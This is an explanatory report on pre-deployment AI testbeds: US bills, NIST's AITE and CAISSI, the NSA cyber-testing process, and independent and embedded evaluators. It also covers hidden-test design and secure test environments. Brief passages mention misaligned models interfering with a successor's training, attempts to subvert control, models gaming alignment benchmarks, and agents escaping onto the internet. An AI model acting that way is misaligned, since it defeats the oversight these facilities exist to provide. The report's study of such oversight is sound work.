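# AI testbeds: designing, staffing, paying for and judging facilities that test models before deployment

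## What an AI testbed is and which ones exist

An AI testbed is a facility for testing artificial intelligence (AI) models under controlled conditions, usually before anyone uses them. Governments run most of the well-known ones. The usual argument for testbeds is that a model's good record in one setting is weak evidence that it will do well in another. For example, some AI devices that detect a collapsed lung had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and high accuracy at one clinical site, but did worse at a second site with different patients. Unless someone tests the device before the second hospital adopts it, the hospital discovers the problem only after using the device on patients.

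That example comes from Tina Huang's *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (2022), a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress. Huang, then at Stanford University, described a testbed as "typically a facility staffed with subject-matter experts" who rigorously evaluate one type of technology with a variety of tools and methods. The *TEST AI Act of 2025* (S. 1633), a bill from five U.S. senators, defines a testbed as "a facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology's functionality, performance and security.

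Only Huang's definition requires staff. Under the Senate bill, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, "may hire" experts but need not. An unattended server that runs a model against hidden test data and reports a score could therefore count as a "mechanism" under the bill, but it would not meet Huang's definition. Her definition leaves out transparency and replicability, so a group of experts who examine each model in their own way and keep their notes private would satisfy it. The Senate wording is more useful for sorting existing facilities, since some of them are closer to services than to buildings full of specialists. Huang's is a useful reminder that somebody has to decide what to test and whether the results are meaningful.

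### The vocabulary, with one example

Suppose a water utility wants to know whether an AI model could break into its billing server. Testers copy the server onto an isolated machine, hide a file on it and ask the model to fetch the file.

The *model* is the trained network itself. It takes in text (sometimes images too) and produces text, and it does so in *tokens*, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers count and price use by the token. Text alone cannot open a file on a server, so the testers add a *scaffold*: software that passes the model's output to the machine as a command, returns the result and keeps track of the instructions and earlier steps. The model and its scaffold together make an *agent*, which can take many steps towards a goal. The official US definition is much the same. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and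 Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document by the measurement agency, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes an agent as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips it with tools". (US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. It is President Trump's preferred term, as an Associated Press story explains in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).)

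Testers call one attempt at the file a *run*. Agents rarely behave the same way twice, so the testers repeat the attempt and might report that three runs in ten succeeded. If they build fifty such servers and fix a scoring rule, they have a *benchmark*. The rule might be that a run succeeds only if the agent prints the hidden file's contents.

A *system* is the model together with the software, data and safeguards around it in use, such as a chatbot on the utility's website with a customer database and a filter that blocks questions about hacking. The distinction affects how to interpret a result. A model that breaks into the copied server may be harmless behind the website's filter. If a model fails every run, the cause may be that the scaffold cut off the server's replies.

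### What a testbed is not

A benchmark is something that a testbed runs, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Anyone can download a public benchmark and run it on a rented computer. A testbed adds the controlled environment and, in Huang's view, the people who choose the benchmark and interpret the score.

Red-teaming is an activity that can take place inside or outside a testbed. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023*, as a committee rewrote it in December 2024, defines it as "structured adversarial testing efforts". An example is ten security specialists spending a week trying to trick the utility's chatbot into revealing a customer's address. The exercise can prove that a failure is possible, but it usually gives a poor estimate of how often the failure would happen, because the specialists are trying to cause it.

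An audit checks a claim or practice against a standard, and the auditor may work from records without running the model. The main worry is the auditor's independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies pick, and proposes a body to accredit and fund independent assessors. An auditor could well rely on a testbed's report, but the report is not itself an audit.

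A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets firms try out a product under agreed conditions. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommends sandboxes, enabled by the FDA or the Securities and Exchange Commission, where companies and researchers could rapidly deploy AI tools and would share their data and results openly. These sandboxes put a product into use to learn from it, whereas pre-deployment testing comes before use. The plan makes this distinction less clear by also recommending "testbeds" in real-world settings.

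The term is also confusing because many American "AI testbeds" exist to test computers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* uses it for next-generation research computing systems at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to machines with hundreds of nodes. Researchers use them to find out how fast or how efficiently an unfamiliar chip from a company such as Cerebras or SambaNova runs their software. Argonne National Laboratory's testbed is one of these, though Huang suggested it as a template for NIST. That seems only partly apt, because Argonne knows how to share scarce machines among outside users, but a method for comparing chips can't establish whether a benefits agency should trust a model.

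The hardware facilities sometimes evaluate models too. U.S. Department of Energy teams red-team models on them because the machines are large and can hold sensitive data, including classified data. A facility's name is therefore a poor guide to what it does. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, keeps a directory of testbeds whose stated purposes range from setting benchmark standards to "building communities of discovery and practice".

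### From a memo to two bills and a plan

Huang's proposal was narrower than the later ones. She wanted a testbed for AI that the US government buys and uses to serve the public, from simple rule-based programs that sort benefit claims to a planned virtual ranger for the national parks. NIST would run it with help from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. She wrote ten months before ChatGPT's release and worried about discrimination, brittleness and tampering, but did not discuss models that could help build weapons.

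When Senator Ben Ray Luján and five colleagues introduced a bill on AI testbeds in October 2023, NIST's governing statute already had a short clause on testbeds that examine the conditions under which AI systems fail or are successfully attacked. The bill would have expanded that clause so that testbeds also examined the risks of misuse and supported the development of guardrails. The Commerce Committee's December 2024 version replaced the bill's whole text with a seven-year pilot and would have repealed the existing clause. NIST and the Department of Energy would have run the pilot jointly, focusing on AI that federal agencies use or are considering. The bill stalled before a floor vote, according to CDO Magazine's *Senate Reintroduces Bill for AI Testbed Program* (2025), and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

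The Senate bill that Luján and four others introduced on 7 May 2025 is more cautious. Its testbeds are mainly for finding out whether measurement standards for AI are feasible, including standards for reliability, privacy, bias and data leaks. The Commerce and Energy departments get 180 days to sign an agreement, then 90 days to set up a working group of at most ten members, which gets a year to write a strategy. The testbeds must follow that strategy, but they are due two years after enactment. If each step takes the full time allowed, about three months remain to build them.

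The 2025 text also adds "transparent" to the December 2024 text's call for "rigorous and replicable" testing, and drops the provision for a classified testbed where necessary. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on introduction. Like its predecessor, it lapses if Congress has not enacted it by the end of the session, in January 2027.

Separately, a U.S. executive branch plan recommended in July 2025 that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) invest in testbeds where researchers could pilot AI systems in fields such as farming, transport and health care and "translate them to the market". Their aim differs from Huang's because they help developers finish a product, and checking the product on behalf of the people it will affect is at most a side benefit.

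Little money has followed the plan so far. NSF announced a little over $2 million in planning grants, which pay for preparing testbeds rather than running them. NSF presented the grants as carrying out the plan, but it had launched the initiative behind them under the previous administration, in line with President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, and described it at the time as a way to advance safety and security. The plan seems to have given an existing programme a new justification. It also proposed a "virtual proving ground" for military AI, but Breaking Defense could not establish whether that meant a physical site or a simulation.

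The closest thing to Huang's original idea is an agreement between agencies. NIST lists a memorandum under which its AI testing centre supports evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, the GSA's platform for giving federal agencies access to AI tools. The agreement involves the two agencies she proposed as hosts and serves roughly the purpose she intended, but it was not set up by statute.

### The main facilities

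Two of the bodies in the table below have changed their names, and older documents use the old ones. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials, so "UK AISI" covers both. Its American counterpart also started as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name appeared on 12 October in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre has remained part of NIST throughout.

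| Facility | Host | What it tests | Who may submit | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) | NIST | Models, on hidden data from several fields | Anyone who accepts the rules | Yes, on a leaderboard |
| Mjölnir and its extension, Stormbreaker | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for the Department of Energy | AI for the energy sector | Meant for utilities, technology providers and researchers | Unclear |
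| CAISSI | NIST | Capabilities that threaten national security; foreign models | Developers, by voluntary agreement; staff also test publicly available models | Some |
| NSA-led process under Executive Order 14409 | National Security Agency | Cyber capability of frontier models | Frontier developers | Unclear; the threshold is classified |
| UK AISI | UK government | Risks from frontier models | Developers, by agreement; staff also test publicly available models | Some |
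| Testing and Experimentation Facilities | Partners across the European Union | AI software and hardware in realistic settings | Mainly companies with a product to test | Unclear |

AITE and CAISI share a parent agency but do different work. Under NIST's (2026) road map for AITE, organisations supply a dataset with a task, and developers supply models. The data is *sequestered*, meaning developers never see it and so cannot train a model on it. The programme launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model. The tests all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that scores on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. It wants AITE eventually to offer hundreds of tests and to run automatically. AITE would then be a clear example of the Senate's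 "mechanism" but a doubtful case under Huang's definition.

CAISSI focuses on what a model might help someone do. Its duties, listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. The NSA's work is classified. Because that work has a secret threshold, it fits poorly with the word "transparent" in the 2025 bill, though it would have been compatible with the 2024 committee text.

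The energy and European facilities are closer to ordinary product testing. ExecutiveGov's *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* describes Mjölnir as a testbed for checking the cybersecurity and reliability of models before the energy sector depends on them. The U.S. Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker in July 2026 in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Stormbreaker adds language models and agents that work in power systems and with the computers that control physical equipment. The Next Web's *EU launches four new testing facilities to develop responsible AI* (2023) reports that EU member states, the European Commission and 128 partners committed €220 million to four facilities, some physical and some virtual, for fields that include manufacturing and health care.

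CAISSI still publishes some work, though how much is disputed. It co-wrote the October guidance on incidents, and on 24 November it released a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026 is therefore too strong, taken literally, in reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The story also said that Congress had been asking since August why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped.

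The complaint has more merit when it comes to reports on particular models. In July 2026 the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST (2026) found that it may be harder to hijack than other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released the same month, covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. The other assessments of named models that NIST lists from the CAISI period also concern Chinese developers. The list includes a joint pre-deployment test with the British, but that dates from when both bodies were still called safety institutes.

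## Choosing who runs the testbed and on what terms

The founder of a testbed must settle five questions before buying any computers: who hosts it, what its legal basis is, which models it tests, how early it receives them, and who acts on the results. The answers depend on one another. If no law obliges developers to hand over their models, the founder has to make cooperation attractive, usually by promising secrecy and quick results. These promises limit what the testers can publish and what they have time to test. If nobody has to act on the results, a developer can release a model despite a damning report.

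The US government settled these questions twice within a month in 2026, once through a standards body and once through an intelligence agency. Neither arrangement requires developers to submit anything, but the two differ on most other points.

### A standards body

On 5 May 2026 the NIST centre now called CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow its staff to evaluate models before and after release and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to try. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some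 on unreleased models.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with the centre in August 2024, which have since been renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The early deals had two weaknesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. They left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The three new signatories reduce the first problem but may do nothing for the second, since the May announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" and a better-informed government but includes no commitment to publish. It also sets no deadline for handing over a model and gives the centre no power to delay a release, so any action on the results is left to the developer.

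The case for a standards body is that it specialises in measurement and neither regulates the developers nor gathers intelligence. Industry likes the idea. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the centre "the right institutional home within government" for this work. He also stressed that companies would take part voluntarily, so his endorsement is good evidence that developers will cooperate but weaker evidence that the testing is demanding.

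The main objection is that a small civilian office is easy to reorganise, and CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

Its reporting lines have shifted too. In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's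 leadership closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's work, and that someone could alter or play down its findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that working closer to the president will bring the centre's officials prominence and perhaps more money for its small budget. Both could turn out to be right. A test result is more likely to change a decision if the people making it know the tester. But those people also want American developers to move fast, and outsiders have less reason to trust a reassuring report if those people could have edited it. An informal reporting line makes any interference hard to detect, because an informal request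 may leave no record.

A founder can reduce this risk fairly easily by giving the director a fixed term and putting in writing who may see or change a report before publication. A determined government could still interfere, but it would have to do so openly.

### An intelligence agency

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after the CAISI agreements. It gives the NSA the main role in a separate testing process that covers only cyber capability. The third section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out the process.

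As a first step, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", along with a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director, among others. Developers learn of the assessments only "as appropriate".

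The next arrangement is a voluntary framework for developers. For example, a company training a model that turns out to be very good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help to choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

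Under the order's wording, the window lasts at most 30 days and comes before the early release to partners, whereas Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes it as 30 days before publication. The window was 90 days in an earlier draft, which Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter window because developers could comply without delaying their releases.

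The section cannot be read to authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order would not stop a company from releasing a model the day after receiving an alarming assessment. The designation is mostly a way to get a model to defenders early. Another part of the order has the Department of Homeland Security help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

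The argument for the NSA as host is that its staff attack and defend computer systems themselves, so they are well placed to judge whether a model's output would help a real intruder. The agency's secrecy would also be useful, for the same reason that AITE hides its test data. The NSA is keen to get access to models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director did not identify the companies taking part.

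*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Breaking Defense quotes a sharper objection from Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA applies a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest.

The order itself attaches no penalty to the label, but a developer that thinks the NSA has applied it wrongly has no published criteria to argue from. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, contrasts this with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI into risk tiers are public. The White House also did not publish the voluntary framework when it finalised it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing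 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The NSA process is also less separate from CAISSI than it looks. The NSA's director has to consult Cairncross, among others, and the CAISSI officials would report to Cairncross. If the October plan goes ahead, a developer that wants a second government opinion on its model's hacking ability will get one from a process that involves the same official.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

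Both American arrangements are voluntary, and the executive branch may have had little choice. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck calls voluntary testing "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that existing national security statutes offer no obvious basis for making a company submit its model. China has required filings for generative AI services since 2023, and since August 2025 the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and cooperate with regulators.

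That is one executive's reading of the law, and the government has other ways to apply pressure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may feel less free to refuse a voluntary test, even though suspending a model is different from testing it.

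The argument for mandatory testing is that it would cover more models. The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the voluntary process could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. A mandate addresses only the first, since a statute could require every developer to take part and still define covered models too narrowly or allow too little time for review.

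The argument against requiring developers to submit models for testing is that testers need more than a copy of the model. They also need a version without safeguards, someone to explain how the model works, and advance notice of when it will be ready. A willing company supplies these, but one compelled by law may supply only the minimum. This seems a good reason to write the duty carefully, for example by specifying which versions a developer must hand over. It is a weaker reason to have no duty, because the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to stay away if testing is voluntary.

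Some members of Congress want to go further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, covers security testing of frontier models. Until such a bill passes, the founder of an American testbed should expect to have to persuade developers to use it.

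### Research centres and national laboratories

Koopman's complaint is about the developer's position, while Mingyan (Iris) Liu is more concerned with error. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. She argues that this weakens the framework's credibility because no outside expert can catch a mistake.

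That criticism is a little too harsh on the NSA, since under the order three departments develop the benchmark together. But the order doesn't make clear whether the "determination" it reserves to the NSA's director is the choice of threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both. On any reading, everyone involved works for the government and has access to the same secrets, so Liu's point about outside validation still holds.

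Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are usually run by a university or a non-profit company and work for the government under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. She wants the Department of Defense to designate qualified centres as third-party assessors. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the government's scheme for authorising cloud services. The order sets no criteria for "trusted partners", and she wants NIST to publish some.

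The case for these centres is that they have already done AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies concerned, and that their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Liu accepts that another assessor takes time and resources, but argues that this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This is a better answer on money than on time, because with access of 30 days at most, a second assessor would have to work alongside the NSA or take days away from it.

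These measures make the centres independent of developers. Making them independent of the NSA, the subject of Liu's complaint, is harder because the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. A centre that gets most of its income from the department may hesitate to report that the NSA has set a threshold badly.

A national laboratory could help. Lawrence Livermore, which hosts the Mjölnir testbed, is a federally funded research centre, but the order's section on frontier models does not name its sponsor, the Department of Energy. The national laboratories also have cleared staff and the machines that department teams already use to red-team models.

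The objection to the Department of Energy is that it has a stake in AI's success. The July 2025 plan calls for it to invest in testbeds that help bring AI products to market. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service describes alongside the order, directs the energy secretary and others to work with industry on the security of advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. A department that develops a technology with companies is not an ideal judge of it. One way to address this is to have NIST design the tests and report the results while the laboratory supplies the machines and the cleared staff. The joint pilot in the Senate committee's 2024 text could have accommodated that arrangement.

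### Accredited private evaluators

All the hosts so far are part of the government or depend on its funding. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh think this is becoming a weakness. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), they argue that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode independent agencies' ability to provide neutral technical oversight. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

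They propose a federal clearinghouse to oversee private auditors. It would accredit firms against minimum standards and collect fees from AI companies that opt in, which would help new auditors enter the market. Its most important function would be to assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor that the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. An auditor assigned by the clearinghouse would gain nothing from the developer by being lenient. They compare this scheme with the auditing of public companies, where an independent board accredits the auditors under government oversight.

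The clearinghouse would be a federal body, so it would presumably be open to the political pressure described in the proposal. Its officials would choose and supervise auditors but not write the findings, which gives some protection. The opt-in fee is a bigger problem because, although it makes the scheme easier to start, it lets a developer that expects a bad audit stay out.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, supports a role for third parties but thinks that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor needs a clear claim and an agreed way to check it, and there are no settled methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. For example, companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

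Her objection is weaker for narrower tests. Two competent firms should agree on whether an agent fetched a hidden file from a copied server. A clearinghouse could begin by accrediting evaluators for tests like that one and leave tests for loss of control to researchers who publish their evidence. However, the public might think an accredited firm's approval covers more than it does.

### Evaluators inside the companies

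In autumn 2026 two developers tried working without a separate facility and gave outside evaluators desks in their own offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in September that every frontier company give third-party evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding external evaluators within the developer. External evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer's own staff may have used it for months, and a misaligned model could have done harm inside the company, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring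 covers every use of the model, and evaluators can't learn about those procedures from a copy of the model. Apollo evaluates models for a living and was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still serious for anyone planning a testbed, because a facility that receives only finished models cannot solve these problems by testing the models more thoroughly.

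Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see the material and share their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. But the company cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

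METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, made clearer how much the right to redact matters. The study, which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, opens with a summary of the redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It let METR share its highest-level conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

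So readers get METR's conclusion and a fair idea of what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves. Cotra warns about this reliance on opaque judgement. The right to disclose redactions is still worth having, because without it readers could easily mistake the unredacted evidence for all the evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues more bluntly, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. The point about authority is the most damaging to Amodei's comparison, because a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's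 authority. The social ties are harder to judge, because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and a government testbed would have to recruit from the same small community.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI is letting credible evaluators in without being forced to, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

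Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on any request for further access. It covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and will list which access requests OpenAI granted or refused. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

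Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which undercuts the purpose of embedding. Evaluators are put inside a company mainly to examine models before the public gets them, and the public will learn nothing about those models from this pilot. The committee will learn the results and may be able to act on them, but it belongs to the organisation being assessed.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for models' attempts to subvert control during training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo plans two public reports. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI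 formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A founder negotiating with developers could borrow several of these clauses for a separate testbed, above all the right to publish what the company refused or removed. Embedding evaluators in a company is a weaker substitute for a separate testbed, because they work on the company's machines for as long as the company agrees, and another team may not be able to repeat their work. EconoTimes reports a related point about the METR team from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A testbed with its own machines and hidden tasks can give every developer's model the same test.

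## Building the controlled environment

A testbed's staff have to control what resources each model gets, who sees the test data, who can copy the model, and what the model can affect outside the test. If conditions are unequal or questions leak, developers' models don't all get the same test, which spoils the results. A stolen model, or an agent that escapes onto the internet, can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test.

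To compare two models on the water utility's copied billing server, the staff give both the same instructions, tools and compute budget, which is the most tokens, time or money a model may use in a run. They also build a fresh copy of the server for each run, because files that one agent leaves behind could help the next. Equal conditions sometimes make the results less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that results under this cap understate what the models can do.

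The hidden file's contents also have to stay secret. Locking the folder isn't enough, because every test shows the questions to a model.

Developers need to keep a model's *weights* secret. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. A facility that holds weights needs computers with few or no connections to other networks and a short list of people who can log in. Isolating the computers also helps contain an agent during a test.

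The staff also log every prompt, command and reply. Without a log, they couldn't tell whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because the server crashed. But an agent can work for hours, and few people will read the whole record. The AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Reading a log afterwards can't prevent harm, so dangerous tests also need to be monitored live, by people or software.

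Some tests need a classified room, because judging whether a model's advice about a weapon is right may require classified knowledge. The AI Security Institute considers this kind of expertise an advantage of government testers. The U.S. Department of Energy has separate systems for open, controlled and classified data.

### NIST's hidden tests

AITE has separate tracks for data providers and model providers. According to NIST's launch notice (2026), a data provider receives measurements of top models on its own dataset, and a model provider learns how its model compares with others on the same data. A hospital, for instance, could learn which of ten models reads its scans best without giving the scans to ten companies.

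In an earlier programme, ActEV, NIST ran outside developers' video-analysis software on its own hardware, using data withheld from the developers, and posted the results on a public leaderboard.

AITE's quantum task concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons and are hard to tune. NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) sets out the procedure. The model gets a fixed prompt and a small patch of a chart that physicists use for tuning, and must give the probabilities that the patch shows no dot, one dot or two. NIST computed the correct answers from the physics and geometry of the charts, and four experts independently checked them by eye. To score a model, NIST squares the gap between each probability and the correct value, averages the three squares for each image, and then averages over all 641 images.

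A perfect score is 0. A model that assigned one-third to each possibility regardless of the picture would score at most 0.22. If the right answer is "one dot", the squared gaps are 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9, which average 2/9. The example model in NIST's *AITE Test Results* did worse, scoring 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.30).

The model also did badly in genomics. NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) introduces a task in which the model is given an image of a small region of the genome and a description of genetic variants, and must decide whether software identified all of them correctly. Over 10,000 trials its average error rate was 56%, when answering "yes" every time would give 50%. NIST's *AITE Overview* identifies the model only as an open-source example from autumn 2025, so the exercise was mainly a trial of the testing setup.

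The third task is harder to interpret. The model sees three frames from a scripted video, most of them filmed from a distance, and says whether they contain evidence of a public safety event. The scoring formula in NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) counts a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss and assumes that real events make up 1% of cases, so the false-alarm rate has 1,980 times the weight of the miss rate. A single false alarm in the 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score, where lower is better.

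The example model scored 0.069. Either it raised no false alarms, or NIST meant to reverse the weights. Reversed weights would make more sense for an emergency service, since missing a fire is presumably worse than making a dispatcher look at three pictures. Outsiders can spot this oddity only because NIST published the formula. Other facilities should also publish their scoring rules, which they can do while keeping the data secret.

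Secrecy can still fail. NIST accepts any model that works with AITE's programming interface and meets the evaluation criteria. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every test image, and secrecy depends on the developer not keeping copies. Running the model on NIST's hardware, as in ActEV, avoids this problem.

Each published score also reveals a little about the hidden data. A developer that submits fifty slightly different versions of a model and keeps the best one has partly fitted it to that data without seeing it. NIST could limit the number of entries or replace the data from time to time. It would also need to check who is behind each entry, because a company that supplied both a dataset and a model would know the answers to its own test.

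A data owner should ask about security as well. NIST promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. But the NIST (2026) road map lists sufficient security for such data as a feature of AITE "in its full realization", which suggests that some of the security work is unfinished.

### A testbed that attacks the model

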